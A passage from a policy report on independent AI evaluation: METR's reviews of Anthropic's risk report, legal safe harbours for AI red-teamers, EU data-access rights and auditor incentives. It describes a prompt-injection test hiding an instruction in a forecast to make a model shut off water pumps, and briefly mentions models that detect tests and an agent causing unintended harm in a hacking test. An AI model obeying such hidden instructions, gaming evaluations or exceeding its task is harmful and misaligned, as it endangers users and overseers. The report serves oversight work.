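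A subtler limit is that evaluators who depend on invitations have to consider whether they will be invited again. In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive claims. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes their report easier to trust, but honesty can't remove the problem. European Commission staff who evaluate a model under Article 92 don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

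### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its models, under very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions where the stakes are high. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they did not receive that access.

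The second review was part of an eleven-week study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR published the main results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

| | October review of misalignment risk | November study of AI research |
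|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | About 15 staff interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use; a private version of the risk report |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, from 12 August to 29 October |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact non-public information |
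| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

#### The October review

The October reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

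This is much weaker support than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests, because the conclusion rests on the model's limited capability. If the next model is much more capable, the October review offers little reason to think that the risk is still low.

The reviewers could not independently check the facts in Anthropic's risk report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether staff had left out an inconvenient test. They could also read examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

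Anthropic didn't use its veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during its review of the draft. But if a company can block any evaluation in a series, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

#### The November study

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that progress on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had sped up 1.9 times. That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

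The speed of research matters for safety because a developer whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR, which Anthropic had hosted for eleven weeks, could therefore publish a finding that the company would probably have preferred to avoid.

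METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In this respect, METR's terms are better than the Illinois law, under which the developer itself describes and justifies what it has cut from an audit report.

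But the most informative evidence was still missing. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Independent readers are most useful when experts disagree about what evidence means, but here they couldn't see it. Losing the power to veto a report limits a company less if it can still remove most of the evidence for the report's conclusions.

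### When readers have to trust the evaluator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who went to OpenAI, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). In her personal view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies goes beyond what the science can yet support. Developers rarely make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

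The methods are unsettled too. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra adds that nobody can confidently put an upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. An evaluator who declares a model safe enough is therefore giving an expert opinion, and another expert might disagree on the same evidence. If the evidence stays private, the field can't learn which opinions were right or turn them into standards.

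Anthropic defends private access by arguing that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. The case for secrecy is strong for details of how to attack a system but weaker for information that would help competitors. Keeping that information secret may slow a dangerous race, as Anthropic suggests, but it also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

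Cotra's argument is weaker for narrow factual questions. A competent evaluator can count how many people are able to copy a model's weights and report the number without publishing the access list. The water company could reasonably rely on METR for that number. It should be much more cautious about a summary judgement that a model is unlikely to turn against its users, especially if the evaluator saw only a document the developer had written.

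A developer could get a second opinion without publishing the unredacted evidence by showing it to another evaluator with no ties to METR. This would at least reveal whether two expert teams reach the same conclusion. In the EU, the AI Office could demand much of the same material under Article 91 if necessary to assess compliance, and the developer would then have no say in who read it.

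## Independent researchers: legal risk, safe harbours and vetted access

METR could question OpenAI's researchers because OpenAI had invited it, but the university researcher who wants to inspect the pump software has no invitation. She can't get hold of the software, so she opens an ordinary account with the developer of the model behind it and imitates the supplier's set-up. She feeds the model invented tank levels and hides an instruction in a demand forecast to see whether an outsider could make the model switch off every pump.

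A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban a researcher for testing a system in good faith. It does not entitle the researcher to see the supplier's code or the developer's logs, which would require a right of access. EU law gives such a right to approved researchers who study the largest online platforms, but not to those who study high-risk AI.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

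An independent researcher's legal risk starts with the terms she accepted when she opened her account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers. The terms for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as getting round a model's guardrails. Developers wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but researchers have to try the same attacks to test whether a safeguard holds.

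A developer that notices a researcher's tests can close her account, and it may not have to give a reason or hear an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Their most detailed example is Reid Southen, an artist who helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

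This evidence shows that suspensions happen but not how often. Southen is a co-author of the proposal, and the group withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers. The group also drew on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do safety research, which left out anyone deterred by the risk.

The threat of a ban also affects what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research focused on a few models, including Meta's Llama 2, because researchers who have downloaded the weights can keep testing without an account. Other researchers might choose milder problems or share their findings only with close contacts.

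Researchers also risk being sued, which would be worse than a ban. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, ruling that a person who is allowed to use a computer doesn't violate the Act merely by using the computer for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a researcher with a valid account more than one who opens a new account after a ban. It is less clear how the Act applies to prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

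In 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. A large newspaper can afford to contest such an allegation in court, but a doctoral student might drop a research project after one letter from a lawyer.

Criminal charges are less likely. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer charge people under this Act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only security research. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should also explicitly cover research into bias, toxicity and harmful outputs. Testing the model with an instruction hidden in the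 demand forecast is security research. If the researcher instead checked whether the model leaves poorer districts short of water in a drought, the policy probably wouldn't apply.

Researchers may also face legal risk under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought their difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from Section 1201. If so, companies' account rules are a more urgent problem for researchers than Section 1201.

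Even researchers who face no legal risk see only what the developer chooses to show them, and the developer can later withdraw that access, as social media companies have done. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Two promises for developers to make

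Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

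The technical safe harbour covers account bans, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, explain its decisions, hear appeals and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests.

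Researchers would also have to limit their tests to the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting services, and stop and report it if they came across other people's data. They would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but kept "sole discretion" over that decision. Under such a policy, a developer embarrassed by a finding can decide afterwards that the researcher did not act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues propose judging researchers by their conduct, which they could defend in court if necessary.

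Under the proposal for researcher accounts, universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and issue access keys that the developer can trace. The organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. A developer that refused to share control could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. A weakness of advance approval, which the proposal acknowledges, is that a developer could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

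A developer's promise binds only that developer. It would cover the researcher's imitation of the pump software, but to test the real product she would also need promises from the supplier and the water company. A company also cannot waive the criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even for a safety test, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection.

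### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

If the hidden instruction makes the model switch off the pumps, the fault may lie in the model, in the instructions around it or in both, and other products built on the same model may share it. At the 2024 workshop Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that AI research lacks the rules software security has about whom to tell of a flaw and when. For instance, it isn't clear whom to tell when a flaw also affects companies using the developer's model.

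In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors addressed this in a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, the problem it tackles is that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or they tell one developer but not others whose systems have the same flaw.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises the paper's three recommendations. Researchers would use a standard report form, so developers could reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. For the pump test, a useful report would include the exact forecast, the model version, and the number of runs in which the pumps stopped. Developers would offer legal and technical safe harbours. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would track known flaws and what developers had done about them.

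The centre is the most ambitious idea, and the most useful for a water company, which might otherwise never hear about a flaw in the model. Its list of weaknesses would also be useful to attackers, so it would have to warn the affected companies before publishing. In April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for flaw reports and discussing a pilot of the centre.

### What companies and governments have adopted

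OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. The rest of the industry changed less, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it. According to HackerOne, this may also help distinguish research from a data breach under some privacy laws. Small suppliers can use the standard wording instead of drafting their own policy. But adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in more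 testing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Besides requiring testing before release, it requires signatories to support outside evaluators once a model with systemic risk is on the market. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where it exists. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

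Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Evaluators keep this protection if they meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally misuse confidential user data, and they delete any that they come across.
- They do not intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety.
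- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

This promise is good, but it covers only a small group. The developer must publish its selection criteria, but it still chooses the evaluators. This part of the code does not protect researchers who never applied or were turned down. The code's exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

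American lawmakers have done less for independent researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. The Illinois audit law gives independent researchers no access, and California's register of auditors might even restrict their testing. The Justice Department's promise is only a policy, so a later administration could withdraw it.

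### What a sound safe harbour must specify

A rule that protects researchers based on their conduct covers a student, a journalist or an artist like Southen as well as a professor. A rule based on status is easier to administer but leaves out people who have made important discoveries. Conduct is the better criterion for tests run with an ordinary account. Before giving a researcher access to a model without safeguards, it is reasonable to ask who she is and whether her institution will vouch for her.

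The safe harbour should cover research on bias and dangerous outputs as well as security. It also needs a rule for AI agents, which can cause harm the researcher never intended, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. The code's conditions mostly concern an evaluator's intentional acts, so she wouldn't necessarily lose the developer's protection over an accident. But the developer can't excuse harm to somebody else's computers. A sound policy would require tests of hacking ability to be isolated from the internet.

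Under the code, a signatory can't delay publication of a researcher's findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. That is about six weeks, compared with about thirteen under the usual 90-day rule. Six weeks may be enough to adjust a model, but a water company that has to change its control system could need longer. The researcher should therefore be free to warn affected operators immediately, even while she keeps the details from the public.

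Longpre and colleagues found evidence of a process for appealing against bans at only three of the seven developers in 2024. Developers should answer appeals with reasons by a fixed date, and ideally someone outside the company should review the decision. Appeals should be quick, because a researcher who wins after four months can't repeat the test that got her banned if the developer has replaced the model and the old version is gone.

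**What counts as retaliation.** Lawsuits and bans clearly count, but a developer could also withdraw research funding or stop answering an evaluator's emails. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps in getting into its access programmes. The code's prohibition on "legal or technical retaliation" would probably not cover a quiet refusal to work with someone again. The code also gives the evaluator no way to enforce the promise herself, although the AI Office could ask the developer to explain its conduct.

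### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers something that no safe harbour can: a right to data that a company would prefer to keep private. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". A vetted researcher is one whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project. She has to show that she:

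- belongs to a research organisation, such as a university
- is independent of commercial interests
- discloses who funds the project
- can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information
- needs the data she asks for, for the period she asks for, and asks for no more than is proportionate
- will use it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, or what platforms do about them
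- will publish her results free of charge

*If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how strictly regulators applied these conditions to Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid promotion on TikTok had influenced Romania's 2024 presidential election.

They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's online portal for requests opened. Applicants can go to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. They chose the Dutch coordinator, which could only give an opinion because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland and the Irish coordinator had to decide under Irish law. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

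The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not said enough about its independence, its security measures, its need for the data, or how it would publish results without exposing personal information. It also failed to prove that its members, who worked full time at universities, qualified as researchers. The supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority, a requirement unrelated to protecting TikTok's users.

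Two team members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets a standard similar to the one they failed to meet. In its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it asks for a detailed application showing that each condition is met.

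If they had succeeded, the Irish coordinator would have sent TikTok a reasoned request for the data. A platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because handing the data over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. The platform can suggest how to provide the data, but under the European Commission's detailed rules the coordinator doesn't have to follow the suggestion. An article on Mondaq says the Irish coordinator can later end the access of a researcher who no longer meets the conditions.

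This arrangement's main advantage over an invitation is that the platform no longer makes the decision, but this has had little practical effect so far. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received any data. A Commission official told Brandstätter that the process was improving. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) records that regulators met the platforms on 19 May to help get the first requests started. The Irish regulator handles most of the work because most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

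Researchers and platforms also disagree about what data researchers are entitled to. The DSA never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word as ready-made sets of anonymous statistics. A researcher who wants to know why moderators left a post online might need the platform's internal moderation guidelines, which statistics can't replace.

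Article 40 has a simpler route for data that is already public, and the Commission has enforced this provision. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had banned eligible researchers from collecting the data automatically. AI developers can still ban researchers who break comparable terms, but such terms can be unlawful on a very large platform.

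### ChatGPT is covered, but the pump software is not

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) explains that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the DSA has no category for very large AI services. The extra duties that come with designation start four months after the company is notified, so researchers should be able to request data about ChatGPT from December 2026.

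Under Article 40, researchers can ask only about services that the European Commission (2025) has designated. A political scientist could, for example, ask for records that show how often ChatGPT gave people wrong information about voting. It is much less certain that "data" could include the model's weights. The designation also would not help anyone inspect the pump software, because its supplier accesses its model through a separate business service.

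The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right for high-risk systems. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) traces this to the Act's origins in product safety law. Legislators left most checks to suppliers, assuming they were best placed to assess complicated AI systems. The DSA, by contrast, deals with risks to society as a whole, which a platform has little reason to look for and a regulator may not spot alone.

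Hartmann and colleagues find the omission surprising because a recital to the AI Act encourages access to high-quality datasets for researchers. This argument is fairly weak because the recital concerns data for developing and assessing AI, not a right to inspect other people's products. Their argument from past audits is better. In the Gender Shades study, outside researchers showed that commercial face analysis worked worse for Black women, a problem that the US standards agency's regular tests had not measured. Several companies then improved their products. Journalists exposed the German payments company Wirecard as a fraud after professional auditors had examined it several times without discovering this.

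These are famous successes, so they don't show how often outside researchers find something that internal checks missed. Most of the AI examples also needed only black-box access, which could be a reason to start with safe harbours, since these are much less burdensome than a legal right to private data. But black-box testing is possible only if researchers can query the system. Gender Shades tested systems through commercial interfaces that were open to customers, whereas the pump software's supplier sells only to water companies. A safe harbour alone wouldn't let outside researchers test products like that.

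Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to amend the AI Act so that outside auditors can get data and model access, at least for high-risk systems. They would also open the private data available under the DSA to nonprofits and investigative journalists, whom the vetting rules may exclude. Their examples include AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that had to abandon an audit of Instagram after Facebook objected that it broke the terms of service. The case for including such groups is strong, provided they meet the same security conditions as a university.

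### Misuse, leaks and cost

Developers worry that criminals will pose as researchers. A criminal who tries five hundred ways to make a model write malware looks much like a researcher doing the same. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so a criminal gains nothing from claiming to be a researcher. This works for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because an attacker could do serious damage before anyone reviews the case. Models have also become far more capable of real attacks since 2024. A developer should be able to pause an account immediately if it suspects an attack, as long as an honest researcher can get it back within days.

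Private data might also leak. Records of conversations with ChatGPT could include details of people's illnesses and debts, and technical documents about pumps could help a saboteur. Under Article 40, researchers must meet a security condition before they receive any data, and a regulator can require them to work in a secure environment. For the pump software, the water regulator would probably judge such risks better than a university or the supplier. Some findings may still be too sensitive to publish in full. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review, because other academics could not check it against the data.

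Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Someone has to read the applications, investigate the flaw reports and hear the appeals. Letting universities vet researchers only shifts this work to them, and a small university may not have a lawyer who knows Irish administrative law. The researchers whom companies are least likely to invite could then be unable to afford to use their rights. Very large platforms already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, so the EU could reasonably charge the companies under study for part of the vetting.

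Good safeguards can reduce most of these risks without giving the company a veto:

| Who is at risk | Harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A lawsuit over a good-faith test | A binding promise to treat the research as authorised, with good faith judged by conduct |
| Researcher | A ban in the middle of a study | Reasons, a quick independent appeal and reinstatement |
| Researcher | Pressure to bury a finding | A ban on retaliation and a fixed limit on delays to publication |
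| Company | A criminal who poses as a researcher | Power to pause suspicious accounts; approved institutions and traceable keys for the riskiest tests |
| Company | A leak of trade secrets | Security checks before access, and a regulator who can end it |
| Company | Publication before it can fix a flaw | A private report first, followed by an agreed delay |
| Public | Exposure of personal data | Access only to necessary data, and deletion of any that a researcher finds by accident |
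| Public | A test that damages someone else's systems | Isolated test environments and a ban on disrupting live services |
| Public | A flaw that one company fixes and others never hear about | Standard reports and a centre that alerts everyone affected |
| Public | A danger that neither the company nor the regulator looks for | A right for vetted researchers to get private data, with a duty to publish the results |

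## Who audits the auditors: independence, competence and pay

An auditor can meet every formal test of independence and still do a poor job. The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee, controls access and decides whether to rehire it.

Suppose the pump software's supplier wants an audit report to show to water companies. One firm offers to interview the engineers and simulate burst mains and broken sensors. Another offers to run the software on data from ordinary days last year, at a third of the price. The supplier can hire the cheaper firm without anyone lying, and that firm could probably satisfy a rule like the Illinois ban on financial interests. But over time, firms that propose hard tests lose business to firms that don't.

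Other ties can make an audit less rigorous. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company. An AI auditor may get most of its income from one developer. Its staff may own shares in a former employer, or hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Refusing payment doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since METR's unpaid investigators at OpenAI still had to consider whether developers would invite outsiders again.

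If developers host evaluators permanently, as Amodei proposes, friendships with staff could also weaken the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them away from staff would make their audits worse. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two seems better, although each newcomer then has to learn how the company works.

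### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that a regulator can change these incentives comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions.

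Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

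- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

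The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, the auditors reported 93% of these plants as compliant, whereas 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

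Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

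The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately.

### What carries over to AI

The trial gives AI regulators good reason to doubt that certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment are enough to keep auditors honest. Gujarat had all three, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale while their clients chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where clients choose and pay them, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

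The remedy would be harder to copy in AI audits. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second auditor of an AI system could re-check a plain fact in the same way, but not a judgement about risk, so a regulator couldn't base an auditor's pay on how far two such judgements differ.

A model that can detect tests could also mislead both auditors in the same way. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, because plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their plants more cleanly that day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced, but unannounced tests are much harder to arrange for a model that can detect a test from its content.

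Random re-checks also work best when each auditor does many small audits. If an auditor falsified ten visits and each had a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An auditor that does one large AI audit a year would face only a 20% chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could, and probably should, re-check part of every audit.

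For honest reports to have an effect, a regulator also has to act on them. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. The Illinois penalties would put far less pressure on a large developer than those cutoffs put on the plants.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of AI hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets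 no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, New York City's Local Law 144. It covers software only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one has to audit it, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

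Employers also have a financial reason to stay quiet. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a damaging audit could cost far more.

The audits that employers did publish were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports, more than half of them by three auditors. Some audits used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. One auditor passed tools in violation of its own standards, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool.

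Missing data made even the favourable results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Most of the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of those the researchers could check might have been below that under the extreme assumption that every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

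The city was slow to notice such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

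Another weakness of the law is that it puts the duty on employers, most of whom rent their software. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data. A water company's auditor could have equally limited access, even if it were independent.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act gives auditors much better access. Very large platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year, give it all relevant data and publish its report. In the first round, three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

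Access didn't make the first DSA audits thorough. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give "opinions of legal interpretation". EY audited Facebook partly against Meta's own definitions, including one that treated 72 hours as "timely". A company that can define its own duties can make them easier to meet, as developers can with their frameworks in Illinois.

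EY also examined documents and code for YouTube's recommendation system, but declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not work as intended, but that seems a better reason to test them than to withhold an opinion.

Auditors often skipped the duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, saying the Commission might have significant evidence that EY hadn't seen. That justifies caution, but an auditor can still state what it found and warn that other evidence may exist. Holznagel finds no legal basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions, where scrutiny matters most.

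*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risks. For example, X claimed to have assessed certain data-related risks separately but never produced the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but nothing in Article 37 stops a platform from replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one.

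KPMG (2026) reports "steady improvement" in the second round, with positive opinions up from 72% to 79% and negative ones down from 11% to 6%. But KPMG is one of the auditors, and these figures can't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

Some reformers want to change who pays auditors. The Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked the EU to set up an industry-wide fund for platform audits, but platforms still hire their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund for AI. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the auditors and pay them. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, even the smallest contribution could pay for several moderate audits.

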